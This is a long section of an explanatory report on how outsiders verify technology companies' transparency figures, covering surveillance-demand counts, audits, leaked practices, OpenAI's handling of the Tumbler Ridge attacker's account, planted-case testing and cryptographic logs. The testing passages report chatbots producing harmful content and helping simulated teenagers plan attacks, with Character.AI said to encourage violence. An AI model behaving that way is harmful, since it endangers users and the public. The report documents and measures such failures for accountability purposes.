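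The Inspector General was similarly cautious about these searches in October 2025. His office found fewer violations than before, but it had examined only one year. It would not conclude that the problems were "entirely in the past", according to Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025).

### Checks on companies

An inspector general can demand files from the agency he inspects. Outsiders who check companies usually see only what the company agrees to show them or what a specific law entitles them to see. Their checks also vary in rigor. Accountants who give *reasonable assurance* test enough evidence to state that a figure is correct in all material respects, meaning that any remaining error is too small to matter to a reader. For *limited assurance*, they test less, rely more on questioning staff and looking for odd patterns, and state only that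 they found no sign of a material error. Neither is a guarantee, and the threshold for a material error can be high. If an auditor set it at 5%, a reported total of 20 million removed posts could be wrong by nearly a million and still be judged correct.

The Global Network Initiative (GNI), which brings technology companies together with human rights groups, academics and investors, has the longest-running system of outside checks on how companies handle government demands. Members promise to follow its principles on privacy and free expression. Independent assessors read a company's policies, interview its staff and review a selection of cases, and GNI's board then decides whether the company is making a good-faith effort to comply. In January 2014 GNI announced that the first three members assessed, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, had all complied.

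The assessors did not certify the counts in the companies' transparency reports, and GNI's verdict is not accounting assurance. The cases are examples, so, like the Inspector General's 77 files, they can't give an error rate. GNI publishes a summary, but the assessors' full reports stay confidential. The most serious gap was in national security demands, which American secrecy law barred the companies from showing to the assessors. EFF had resigned from GNI over this in October 2013, after the Snowden leaks showed how much the companies had been unable to discuss. A GNI assessment is therefore reasonable evidence that a company has a process for questioning demands, but very weak evidence of how many it receives.

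EY's work for Meta came closer to an audit of published numbers. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, publishes quarterly figures on how much content it removes under its own rules and how much prohibited content its users still see. In May 2022 it released the results of an assessment by EY, the accounting firm that had been unable to check Vodafone's figures because of secrecy. EY concluded that Meta's figures for the last quarter of 2021 were fairly stated, and that the internal controls behind them were well designed and worked.

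That is stronger evidence than Meta's own word, and it makes a crude error like the FBI's blank dates less likely. But EY tested the figures against Meta's own definitions. If Meta defines hate speech narrowly, an auditor can confirm that it counted the posts correctly without settling whether most readers would count the same posts. EY's conclusion also covered only one quarter, and readers got the firm's opinion without the evidence behind it.

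Germany's case against Facebook began with the report the company published under the country's 2017 law on reporting illegal content. Facebook listed complaints about 1,704 posts for the first half of 2018, while YouTube and Twitter each reported more than 200,000. Facebook had counted only complaints made through a hard-to-find form for that law, leaving out illegal content that users flagged through the ordinary reporting button. In July 2019 the Federal Office of Justice fined the company €2 million for incomplete reporting. Facebook disputed the decision.

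The regulator gave no assurance about any other part of the report. It didn't need access to Facebook's files to see the problem, because anyone with an account could compare the two ways of complaining. Facebook may well have correctly counted every form it received, in which case an auditor who sampled the forms would have found nothing wrong. An AI company could create the same gap by counting only the abuse reports submitted through one web page, and not those sent by email or through the chat window.

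The European Union's Digital Services Act goes further by requiring the largest platforms and search engines to pay for an audit every year. The auditors must give reasonable assurance and reach a separate conclusion of positive, positive with comments, or negative on each duty in the Act. Those duties include publishing transparency reports and sending statements of reasons to the EU's moderation database. Each company must publish the audit within three months of receiving it, along with its plan for fixing any faults, but may remove confidential passages.

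In the first round, published in late 2024, the auditors were satisfied with most of what they examined but found failures at several platforms. They declined to reach a conclusion on some duties that the European Commission was already investigating. These reports give far more detail than EY's opinion on Meta's figures. However, a positive conclusion means that the company met a legal duty, and it doesn't give an error rate for any particular number. The figures in YouTube's report and the EU database still differed widely in the second half of 2025, a year after the first audits.

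## Practices that surfaced only through leaks, lawsuits and lawmakers

An auditor who checks figures against a company's own categories will miss a practice that falls outside all of them. In these five cases, such a practice came to light another way:

| Practice | What company reports covered at the time | Why readers couldn't see it | How it came out | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government demands for push-notification records | Requests for user data, with no mention of this kind | The US government barred Apple from discussing it; Google merged it into its totals | A senator's letter, 2023 | Apple added a separate table |
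| Hemisphere, AT&T's searches of phone records for police | Nothing until 2014, then subpoenas, orders and warrants | An ordinary subpoena set off a search that police paid for | A newspaper, 2013 | The programme got a new name |
| Carriers' sale of phone locations | Legal demands for location | A sale is not a demand | A newspaper, 2018 | Regulators fined the carriers |
| Carriers' failure to tell the Senate about surveillance | Demands received | AT&T's report has no count of customers notified | A senator's letter, 2025 | Carriers now notify for lines the Senate pays for |
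| OpenAI's decision not to call the police about a user | Government requests and child-abuse reports | The decision produced nothing to count | A newspaper, 2026 | OpenAI loosened its rule on referrals |

These cases show that transparency reports can miss something important, but they can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many similar practices are still secret. The list also partly reflects what one senator's staff chose to investigate, since Senator Ron Wyden's office exposed two of the practices and pursued Hemisphere for years. It probably over-represents practices that many people knew about, since any of those people could have revealed them.

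### Push notifications

When an app sends an alert about a new message, Apple or Google relays it to the phone, using a code called a push token that identifies the app on that device. According to WIRED's *Police Can Spy on Your iOS and Android Push Notifications*, police first get the token from the app's developer and then ask Apple or Google whose account it belongs to. The companies' records also show which app received an alert and when, and sometimes contain the alert's text.

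Wyden's office received a tip in spring 2022 that foreign governments were demanding push notification records. Apple and Google told his staff that the government restricted what they could say. On 6 December 2023, Wyden (2023) described the practice in a public letter to the US attorney general and asked him to let the companies talk about it. Both companies discussed it with reporters the same day. American investigators used the method too. WIRED found a February 2021 warrant application in which the FBI sought push tokens in a case about the attack on the US Capitol.

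Apple said the federal government had "prohibited us from sharing any information", according to Axios' *Apple, Google warn governments can spy on you via push notifications* (2023). The statement didn't name the law or order involved, so readers can't judge whether Apple could have fought it. Google said its transparency reports already included requests for push notification data, but only within its totals. Apple's earlier reports apparently did the same. *Apple discloses requests for push tokens for the first time*, from heise online, describes the requests as previously hidden among those for accounts and devices.

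An auditor could therefore have certified both companies' totals without revealing anything about push notifications. Readers could not have inferred the practice from the totals either. In the second half of 2025, Apple received 489 push-token requests, compared with 32,240 requests about accounts.

Apple's separate figures begin in the second half of 2022, when it received 70 requests. It received 277 in the first half of 2024. Publicity may have caused some of the growth by making more police aware of the method. 404 Media's *Apple Gave Governments Data on Thousands of Push Notifications* found one Israeli request that covered nearly 700 notifications, though Apple provided no data in response.

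The exposure changed Apple's policy as well as its report. Its guidelines at first let police obtain the records with a subpoena. Within about a week Apple began requiring a judge's order, as Google already did, according to Reuters' *Apple now requires a judge's consent to hand over push notification data* (2023). Subpoenas still made up 63 of the 192 American requests in late 2025. Apple provided data for 97 of the 192, which is consistent with refusing every subpoena, but its table doesn't give outcomes by type of demand.

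### Hemisphere

The *New York Times* revealed Hemisphere in September 2013, using a slide deck that a local police agency had apparently released after a public-records request. In an earlier letter to the attorney general, Wyden (2023) summarised what the slides and later releases showed. AT&T kept call records going back to 1987 and added four billion a day, including records of calls it carried for other companies' customers. An officer could send AT&T a subpoena about one number, and an AT&T analyst would search the whole collection.

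The analyst could return the numbers a suspect's phone had been in contact with, and the numbers those phones had been in contact with. AT&T could also look for a suspect's new phone. The Bold Italic's *If AT&T Won’t Tell Us the Truth about Surveillance* gives the example of a drug dealer who keeps changing prepaid phones but still calls his mother, his girlfriend and his supplier, so the pattern of calls identifies him.

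AT&T had not published a transparency report when the story broke. Its first, released in February 2014, showed more than 300,000 requests in 2013 (Rolfes, 2014, *AT&T reveals government requested data more than 300,000 times in 2013*).

After a journalist published an AT&T contract document for Hemisphere in 2016, the company said it was only doing what the law required. It said its transparency report covered such demands, it used no special database, and the government paid for AT&T employees' time, not the records.

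AT&T probably did count the subpoenas, as it said. *A Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Use of Administrative Subpoenas* (DOJ Office of the Inspector General, 2019) examined Hemisphere and found that each DEA subpoena named a particular investigation or target. But a reader of the count could not tell a subpoena for one customer's phone bill from one that led to a search of billions of records.

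The review also records that in November 2010 a lawyer for the telephone company, which it calls "Provider B", objected to some wording in the subpoenas. The lawyer said the advanced analysis was covered by the contract and could not be compelled by subpoena. If so, the police had bought part of what they received as a service, and a company reporting on legal demands had no reason to mention it.

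Drug agents also had instructions to keep Hemisphere results out of official files and court papers. They could instead rely on a new subpoena to the suspect's own phone company for the same calls, a practice called parallel construction. The company would have counted that subpoena like any other, even though it was meant partly to conceal the source of the lead. The Inspector General found nothing inherently improper in parallel construction, so long as prosecutors could still learn what they had to disclose to defendants.

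The programme continued after it was exposed. The White House drug-policy office stopped funding it in 2013, but some regional anti-drug programmes paid AT&T directly, under the name "Data Analytical Services". White House funding resumed in 2017. Wyden wrote that the programme avoided an otherwise compulsory, public privacy review because the money passed through regional grants. In September 2024 the Biden administration told his office that it had stopped the funding, according to The Intercept's *DEA Insiders Warned About Legality of Phone Tracking Program* (2025).

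Even inspectors who had read the files could not freely tell the public what was in them. In the 2019 version of the review, Hemisphere's name and most of the details were blacked out, although the Inspector General disagreed with some of the deletions. A fuller version came out in March 2025, after pressure from Wyden and Representative Andy Biggs. It showed that a drug agency supervisor had asked for assurance in 2007 that the programme was legal, and that the FBI had suspended its own use for several months from August 2010.

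AT&T reported 135,842 criminal and civil demands for the second half of 2025, but its report has no line for Hemisphere. If the programme ended when its federal funding did, AT&T may have nothing to report.

### Location data for sale

The same report lists 72,197 legal demands for location information in six months. AT&T says it requires a search warrant before it tells the government where a phone is or was, except in emergencies, and accepts a court order for searches of cell towers. But for years police could also look up phones' locations through Securus, a company that runs telephone services for prisons. The *New York Times* reported on the service in May 2018. The carriers had sold the data to middlemen, who passed it on. Prosecutors said a former Missouri sheriff had used the service to track people without court orders.

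The carriers' legal departments never saw police searches of the location data the carriers had sold, so they had no demands to count. A fuller report would have needed to cover every buyer who could pass that data to the police. AT&T's location section still covers only legal demands. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission fined the largest carriers nearly $200 million over the sales, and the carriers challenged the fines in court.

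### The Senate's phones

The Senate's contracts with AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile required the carriers to notify senators' offices of surveillance requests. Wyden (2025) revealed in a letter to colleagues on 21 May that none of the three had set up a system to do so. This mattered because the Justice Department had secretly obtained the phone records of several members of Congress and dozens of their staff in a leak investigation, as its Inspector General reported in 2024. The carriers fixed the problem for lines that the Senate pays for. Most senators also use personal and campaign phones, and AT&T and Verizon still do not give notice for those, according to Capitol Releases.

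Notification can give customers a chance to contest demands for their data. Google told the *New York Times* about demands for journalists' email records, as their contract required, and the newspaper fought the demands, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation.

Sometimes a carrier has a stronger reason for not disclosing a demand. In 2023 the special counsel Jack Smith subpoenaed phone records of Republican senators while investigating Donald Trump's attempt to overturn the 2020 election. The carriers handed over records without telling the senators, who learned of it when two of their colleagues released the subpoenas in late 2025. The Justice Department had obtained a nondisclosure order, according to The Daily Signal's *4 Takeaways From Senate Probe of ‘Arctic Frost’ Data Collection*. AT&T's general counsel, McAtee (2026), testified at a hearing in February 2026 that federal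 law requires the company to comply with the department's grand jury subpoenas, and that his staff regularly process more than 1,000 legal demands a day.

Readers cannot tell from a count of demands whether a customer was not notified because of a gag order or because the carrier had never set up a way to notify customers. A carrier could make this clear by publishing how many customers it notified, how many such an order prevented it from notifying, and how many it did not notify for other reasons. AT&T's report gives none of these numbers.

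### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* lists the victims as the attacker's mother and half-brother, and five students and an educator at the local secondary school.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI's systems for detecting misuse flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, and that the company banned the account without telling the police. The chats had described gun violence. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation summarised by Fortune (2026).

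OpenAI did not contact the police, because its policy called for a referral only when there was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". Edelson, a law firm campaigning against the company, quotes that wording in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. Edelson adds that some employees wanted to contact the police and that the company's leaders decided against it.

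The public learned of the decision ten days after the shooting, when the *Journal* published its story and OpenAI confirmed that it had considered a referral. By then the company had contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) to offer information, as the force confirmed, according to *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*. OpenAI representatives then met Canadian ministers, who called the meeting "disappointing". Later that week the company revealed that the attacker had had a second ChatGPT account, and announced new safety protocols. It said it would refer the banned account to the police if it discovered the account today, according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account*. In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in a letter.

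OpenAI's report for the first half of 2025 could not have revealed any of this, because no government had asked for the attacker's data. A count of banned accounts would not have helped either. It would have included the attacker's account, and readers would probably have taken that as a sign that enforcement was working, even though the attacker had another account.

Adding a count of referrals would still not have revealed the decision. Suppose two AI companies each ban 5,000 accounts for violent content and refer 10 users to the police. Staff at one company considered a referral in 10 cases and made it every time, while staff at the other considered it in 200 cases and decided against it in 190. Both companies would publish the same two numbers. Readers could tell them apart only if each company also published how many referrals it considered and rejected, and even then somebody would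 have to read the 190 files to judge whether the decisions were right.

There are serious arguments for a narrow referral rule. OpenAI told the *Globe and Mail* that referring users too readily could distress a young person if officers turned up unannounced. If the company referred all of those 200 users and one were planning an attack, the police would investigate 199 people who were not. The chats of someone writing a violent story, or describing a frightening thought, might look much like the attacker's. The attacker's account is also easier to identify after the shooting than it was in June 2025.

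OpenAI has conceded that under its new rule it would have referred the Tumbler Ridge account to police, which it did not do under the old one. The company could apply the new rule to all the accounts it banned for violence under the old one and publish how many it would now refer. That would show whether the Tumbler Ridge decision was a rare misjudgement or whether there were many similar decisions that never became public.

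## Testing a company's response with planted cases

Outsiders learned how OpenAI had handled the Tumbler Ridge account only after eight people had died and a newspaper had investigated. Planted cases let an outsider study how a company handles cases before anything goes wrong. The tester submits an item whose correct treatment is already known, such as a report of an illegal post or a request that a chatbot should refuse, and records what the company does. Because the tester keeps a list of everything submitted, the result doesn't depend on the company's logs and can reveal cases the company missed, which a sample of its records would leave out if nobody recorded them.

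### What 150 out of 200 proves

Suppose a tester opens 200 accounts that break an AI company's rules, and the company bans 150 of them. The detection rate is 75%. Another 200 accounts would probably give a slightly different result, and the usual measure of that variation is the standard error:

√(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points.

Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval of roughly 69% to 81%. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many accounts. If a second company bans 140 of its 200, or 70%, the tester can't tell which company is better, because a gap of five points could easily be chance.

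The detection rate also makes the company's own count more useful. If the company reports that it banned 7,500 real accounts for the same offence, there were probably about 10,000 such accounts (7,500 ÷ 0.75), and it missed about 2,500. But this assumes that real offenders' accounts are as easy to catch as the tester's. If they are better hidden and the company catches only 30% of them, there were 25,000 accounts. The 95% interval doesn't account for this error, and planting more cases of the same type won't reduce it.

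The tester needs harmless accounts too, since a company could catch all 200 offenders by banning everybody. Suppose the tester opens 200 harmless accounts and the company bans none. By the rule of three, it could still be banning up to 1.5% of harmless users. If a million people use the service and 1,000 of them are offenders, the company would ban 750 offenders and perhaps as many as 15,000 innocent people.

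### The EU's hate-speech rounds

The longest series of such tests began in Europe after Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Microsoft signed a code of conduct with the European Commission in May 2016. The companies promised to review most reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours and to remove any content that was illegal. The Commission then arranged for outside organisations, mostly charities and campaign groups, to test the companies.

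*The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech* (Michalon, 2025) describes the procedure. For about six weeks, the organisations looked for posts they considered illegal and reported them as ordinary users. If a platform ignored a report, they tried again through a channel reserved for "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports the platform treats as expert. The planted items were the reports, which concerned real posts.

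Twelve organisations took part in the first round and 36 in the seventh. These are the results by year of publication, except that 2025 is the year of the test:

| Round | Reported posts removed | Reports reviewed within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 28% | 40% |
| 2018 | 70% | 81% |
| 2019 | 72% | 89% |
| 2020 | 71% | 90.4% |
| 2021 | 62.5% | 81% |
| 2022 | 63.6% | 64.4% |
| 2025 | 60.6% | 57.7% |

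The figures for 2016 and 2019 are from the European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Conduct on Hate Speech on line* (2019), and those for 2020 to 2022 are from its *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022). Agence Europe's *Removal of illegal hate content online by Internet giants* gives the removal rate for 2018. It also gives a removal rate of 40% for 2016, but that figure is probably the share of reports reviewed within a day. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* (2026) gives the latest results, from 3,356 reports. The Commission changed its method for that round and warns against comparing the results with those of earlier rounds.

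The early improvement is too large to be chance, and so is the later fall in prompt reviews. The rise in removals from 2021 to 2022 could be chance, since even a random sample of 3,634 reports has a margin of error of about 1.6 points. This sample wasn't random, because each organisation chose posts in its own field and language. The Commission said the figures were not meant to represent all illegal hate speech.

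Language made a large difference. In one independent test that Michalon describes, platforms reviewed 98% of the reports from Estonia and Slovakia but 2% of the 100 from Romania. *Monitoring Report 2026* (2026), by INACH, the network of organisations that coordinated the 2025 round, records that platforms removed nothing in Maltese, even when the testers supplied translations. An EU-wide average therefore depends partly on which countries send the most reports.

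### Checking the platforms' claims

The companies also published their own figures, which the tests could only partly check. In 2019 the video site Dailymotion and the French forum Jeuxvideo.com both claimed to review more than 90% of reports within 24 hours, before the Commission had tested either. In the 2022 round Dailymotion received no reports. Jeuxvideo.com received seven and reviewed them all in time, which is consistent with its claim, but seven reports are too few to prove it. A site that reviewed only 65% of reports in time would still review all seven in time about once in 20 tests (0.65⁷ ≈ 0.049).

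Twitter's figures were harder to compare with the tests. Users reported more than 6.2 million accounts for hateful conduct in 2018, and Twitter acted on about 536,000, or 9%. In the 2022 round it removed 45.4% of the posts the testers reported. The years and units differ, but much of the gap probably reflects the quality of the reports, because ordinary users often report things that are merely rude or that they disagree with. Twitter's ratio therefore reflected both its mistakes and its users' mistakes. The testers avoided most of this problem by reporting only posts they had judged illegal.

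The platforms sometimes disputed those judgements. In 2022 Facebook removed 69.1% of the posts reported to it and disagreed with the testers about 15.5%. If every disputed post stayed online and Facebook was right about all of them, it removed 69.1 of every 84.5 illegal posts, or 82%. The share of illegal posts it removed could therefore be anywhere from 69% to 82%, depending on how many of the disputed posts were illegal.

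Disputes and errors mattered even more in 2025. The European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) reports that every tested platform except X classed a significant share of the cases as disputed or mistaken. Testers seem to have caused many of the mistakes by using the wrong reporting channel. TikTok received 362 reports, of which 241 counted as valid. It removed 67.7% of the valid posts reported through ordinary channels and 83.8% of those reported through special ones. If it left all 121 excluded posts online, its removal rate for the full 362 would fall to between 45% and 56%. Because exclusions can change the result this much, a test remains independent only if the company can't decide afterwards which cases count.

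### Did the platforms know when the test was on?

The Commission told the companies roughly when each round would take place. Several testers thought the platforms could also recognize a round from an unusual burst of reports. One told Michalon that nobody in the relevant departments took sick leave or went on holiday during the test period. A Commission official conceded that the companies probably knew when they were being tested, but doubted that this changed how they handled hate speech.

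Some of the organisations ran "shadow" rounds without telling the platforms. *First Shadow Monitoring Report 2021* (Feijoo and Berecz, 2021) compared 658 reports from these rounds, covering five countries, with the official results for the same countries. The removal rate was 60.5% in the shadow rounds and 62.8% in the official results, a difference that could be due to chance. The share of reports reviewed within 24 hours was almost 13 percentage points lower in the shadow rounds, which is much harder to attribute to chance. The platforms also replied to fewer of the shadow reports.

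The next year's results were stranger. Schoorl and Feijoo (2022), in *Final Shadow Monitoring Report 2022*, describe a round of 269 reports that began ten days after the official one ended:

| Platform | Removed, official round | Removed, shadow round |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 91.9% | 36.8% |
| Facebook | 60.7% | 60.8% |
| Instagram | 45.1% | 43.8% |
| Twitter | 43.2% | 39.2% |
| TikTok | 48.6% | 57.9% |

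YouTube's 36.8% matches 7 removals out of 19, so the sample may have been tiny. But a platform that removed 92% of such posts would almost never score that low by chance, even in a sample that small. YouTube didn't answer any reports in the shadow round. Instagram, however, reviewed 60% of reports within a day in that round, compared with 23% in the official round, so not every platform did better when it might have known about the test.

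Another possible explanation is the reporting channel. In the official round of 2022, the removal rate was 25.4 percentage points higher for posts reported by trusted flaggers than for posts reported by ordinary users. If a shadow round used the trusted channel less, its results would look worse even if the platforms did not suspect they were being tested. Earlier shadow rounds run by the sCAN project addressed this by separating the two channels. According to Michalon, platforms still removed more posts within 24 hours during official rounds, with few exceptions. The evidence therefore favours the testers' suspicion that platforms behaved better during official rounds, although the size of the effect varied a lot by platform.

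Testers can also report posts continuously, so that companies cannot respond well only during a test period. A project called SafeNet did this for two years from January 2023, with between 1,700 and 7,200 cases per platform. Most of the companies fell well short of what they had promised in the code.

Continuous testing by known experts still doesn't show how a platform treats everyone else. The Slovak organisation digiQ found that platforms removed over 85% of the illegal posts it reported through expert channels in 2025. When digiQ used the ordinary channel, Facebook took a median of 41 days to review a report, according to INACH's *digiQ's 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*. TikTok took half an hour but left nearly 80% of the posts online, so it would have ranked first in a test that measured only speed.

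### Whether a chatbot refuses

Outside tests of AI companies have mostly measured only whether a chatbot refuses a harmful request. In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) of McGill University tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI in 420 conversations, held in English and French. The conversations covered six of the seven kinds of harm listed in a Canadian bill. In 145 of them, or 35%, the chatbot produced the harmful content in full.

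Failure rates varied widely around that average. A Claude model failed in 2% of attempts, whereas Gemini failed in 62% through its developer interface and 67% through its public app. With 60 attempts per system, the 95% interval runs from about 0.3% to 9% for Claude and from 50% to 74% for Gemini's developer interface. The gap between those two is too large to be due to chance, but the smaller gap between Gemini's two versions could be.

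ChatGPT failed in 62% of attempts through the developer interface and 38% through its app. The app was running different models, so Steel and colleagues could not tell whether its extra safeguards had helped. These percentages do not measure how often ordinary users receive harmful content, because the testers were trying to obtain it.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, ran a test with CNN that was closer to Tumbler Ridge. In November and December 2025, researchers posing as 13-year-old boys talked to ten chatbots in 18 scenarios about planning school shootings, assassinations and bombings. Eight of the ten were willing to help, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that Character.AI encouraged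 violence in seven cases.

Judging by their headline results, neither test used harmless requests to measure excessive refusals. Steel and colleagues argue that competition corrects excessive caution, because users leave a chatbot that refuses too much, whereas nobody may ever hear about a person a chatbot has harmed. That argument is reasonable for refusals but weaker for police referrals, because an innocent user may never learn which company made the report.

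### What happens after the refusal

A chatbot can refuse every request while the company does nothing about the person making them. It can also answer badly while the company's monitoring system catches the user an hour later. A planted account could test these later steps separately:

| Step | What the tester plants | What the tester sees |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A harmful request | The reply |
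| Detection and ban | An account that keeps making such requests | Whether the account still works |
| Keeping banned users out | A second account for the same person | How long it lasts |
| Appeals | An appeal for a harmless account that the company banned | The answer and how long it took |
| Outside complaints | A complaint about a planted account | Any reply, and whether the account survives |
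| Referral to police | An account that meets the company's published rule | Nothing, unless the police cooperate |

Someone testing OpenAI with an account like the Tumbler Ridge attacker's would have seen it ban the account, but not the staff's debate about calling the police. The tester would have learned more by trying to return with a second account, because repeated attempts could have measured how often OpenAI's systems stopped banned users from returning. *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that the company discovered the attacker's other account only after police had published the attacker's name.

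NATO StratCom COE's *Social media manipulation 2021 2022* tested how well social networks detect fake engagement. Researchers bought fake likes, comments and followers, then checked what the platforms removed. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube removed very few of the accounts involved, if any. An AI company's task is more like finding these accounts than answering user reports, because other users rarely see someone abuse a chatbot.

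### Forbidden material and legal protection

Some cases are illegal to plant, which is why Steel and colleagues left out child sexual abuse material. As a partial substitute, NCMEC might be able to add the fingerprint of a harmless picture to the lists that companies use to recognise known abuse images. A tester would upload the picture, and NCMEC would check whether the company reported it. This test couldn't measure how well a company detects newly generated images, because the lists cover only known ones.

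Referrals to the police need similar care. If a tester poses as a would-be attacker and the company reports the account, officers may turn up at somebody's door. The police would have to know about the test beforehand and be able to identify the planted accounts, without telling the company.

Testers also take legal risks. They may have to give false names and deliberately break the company's rules to look like ordinary users, and the company could close their accounts or sue them. It could also use its terms of service to stop a test whose results it disliked. A written promise not to sue or retaliate would remove much of this risk, provided the testers avoided real users' data, limited the number of accounts and reported dangerous failures privately first. But a company can't waive the criminal law, so tests that involve illegal material or false threats would need a statute or a public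 body with the power to authorise them.

Testers shouldn't have to register each account with the company to get that protection, because the company would then know which accounts to treat well. They could instead give a list of accounts and expected outcomes to a regulator or another third party before the test starts. The company could check the list afterwards, so the testers couldn't quietly drop the cases it had handled well.

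## Cryptographic methods for proving a published count

A tester who gives a regulator a list of planted accounts has to trust the regulator not to leak or alter it. The tester could instead publish the list in sealed form on the first day and open it when the test ends, so that nobody could read or change it in between. Cryptographers have proposed similar methods for court orders, company records and AI models, which would let outsiders check a claim without reading the secrets behind it.

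### Four tools

Cryptographers call this kind of seal a *commitment*. To make one, the tester adds a long random number to the list and runs both through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short fingerprint. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the list, but changing a single account name would change the fingerprint. To open the commitment, the tester publishes the list and the random number, and anyone can repeat the calculation. Without the random number, someone who suspected that a sealed court order named a particular email address could confirm it by computing the fingerprint of that address and comparing the two. Like the signature on a warrant canary, a commitment doesn't prove that its contents are true.

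An *append-only log* is a public list that people can add to but can't edit or shorten without being noticed. The usual design combines the entries' fingerprints (hashes) in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one fingerprint represents the whole log. If the operator alters an old entry, the log no longer matches the fingerprints that outsiders saved earlier. Proving that a log of a million entries contains a particular one takes about 20 fingerprints.

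A *zero-knowledge proof* lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a woman wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls differ in colour, without telling him which is which. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and asks her whether he did. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and she would get 20 answers in a row right about once in a million attempts. Computers use equations to do the same, and can prove, for example, that two sealed documents contain the same email address.

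*Secure multiparty computation* lets several parties calculate a result, such as a total, from numbers that each of them keeps private.

### Sealing court orders

Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, combined all four tools in a system for American court orders that demand user data. They started from a proposal by Stephen Smith, the magistrate judge who doubted that Dallas had no wiretaps. Smith wanted every sealed order to have a public cover sheet giving, for instance, the suspected crime, the kind of data and the length of the seal. Frankle and colleagues replaced the sheet of paper with a public log:

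1. A judge who signs an order posts a commitment to it, with the date on which the seal expires. The judge can add as much of the cover sheet as the court thinks safe.
2. The agency posts a commitment to its request for data, and a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches the judge's order.
3. The company checks the judge's signature, and checks the request against the agency's commitment. It then posts a commitment to the data, with a proof that the order covers it, and sends the data to the agency.
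4. Once or twice a year, the courts calculate totals, such as the number of orders addressed to Google. Each court splits its count into 12 pieces and sends one to each of the 12 regional appeals courts, which add everything up without learning any single court's count.
5. When a seal expires, anyone can ask the judge to open the commitment and can check that the released order is the original. If the court refuses, the public will know that too, as MIT News pointed out.

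Anyone can check the proofs as they appear. A prosecutor who forged a judge's order could not match it to a genuine commitment, so the proof would fail. Readers could also have used such a log to trace the gap between the courts' and the carriers' wiretap counts order by order. If linking a request to one order would reveal too much, the agency can prove that the request matches one of up to 1,000 recent orders without identifying which.

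The system was fast enough for this work. In a simulation on one computer, the 12 appeals courts totalled the counts of 1,000 judges in under 20 seconds once they had the pieces. When 300 judges did the calculation directly among themselves, it took nearly eight minutes. Answering harder questions, such as how many courts had issued more than ten orders to Google, took tens of minutes in the largest tests. An agency would need a few seconds to a couple of minutes to create each proof, and a reader could check it in at most a third of a second.

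The design assumes that agencies and companies may cheat but that courts will post every order. The assumption about courts is generous, given how unreliable their own Wiretap Report has been. *MIT CSAIL's cryptographic system encourages transparency w/public log of data requests* (2018) reports that Smith hoped court administrators would welcome the system "once this proof of concept becomes reality", but the courts still compile the Wiretap Report from forms.

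A year earlier, *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017) addressed a harder case, in which the rules are secret as well as the records. An agency would prove that a secret record complied with a secret rule. It could not back-date records and would have to account for any it deleted. The design would have exposed the FBI's "blanket" letters, which covered telephone records it already had. But the public would learn only that the agency had followed its rule, not whether the rule was a good one. The design also gave companies no role, and Frankle and colleagues later added one.

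### Three companies and one court

Suppose a court signs ten orders in a year and posts ten commitments. Company A receives five of the orders, B three and C two. The companies want to publish their combined total without revealing their individual counts. Each company splits its count into three numbers from 0 to 99. It picks two at random and chooses the third so that the last two digits of their sum match its count. It keeps one of the three numbers and gives one to each of the other companies.

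| Count | Piece for A | Piece for B | Piece for C | Sum of the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 5 | 41 | 87 | 77 | 205, which ends in 05 |
| B: 3 | 12 | 60 | 31 | 103, which ends in 03 |
| C: 2 | 93 | 25 | 84 | 202, which ends in 02 |
| Sum of the column | 146 | 172 | 192 | 510, which ends in 10 |

Each company publishes only the last two digits of its column's sum: 46, 72 and 92. These add up to 210, and the last two digits of that give the total, 10. A has seen one of B's pieces, the 12, and learns nothing from it. But A can subtract its own five orders from the total and conclude that B and C received five between them, so the method hides less in a group of three than in a group of 50.

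An outsider can now catch some kinds of error but not others:

| What goes wrong | What an outsider finds |
|---|---|
| The court adds a second account to an order it has already sealed | The new text doesn't match the fingerprint in the log |
| The court removes an order from the log | The log no longer fits the copies that others saved |
| The companies announce a total of 9 | The published digits add up to 10 |
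| B splits up a count of 2 instead of 3 | The total is 9, but the log holds ten orders |
| The court emails C an eleventh order and neither records it | Nothing, because the log and the total both show 10 |

When B enters the wrong count, the mismatch shows that somebody made a mistake but not who did. To identify who did, each company could seal its count and prove that it equals the number of logged orders addressed to that company.

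The eleventh order stays hidden only because both sides left it out. If C had counted it, the total would have been 11. Frankle and colleagues hoped for a similar effect in their system, since an agency and a company can each see when the other hasn't posted and can tell a judge. They conceded that technology alone can't make people log what happened, and that an agency and a company working together could post nothing. As a fallback, they proposed that trial judges look for the log entries when prosecutors present the data as evidence. That would not have helped with Hemisphere, because drug agents had instructions to keep its results out of court papers.

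### No entry, no effect

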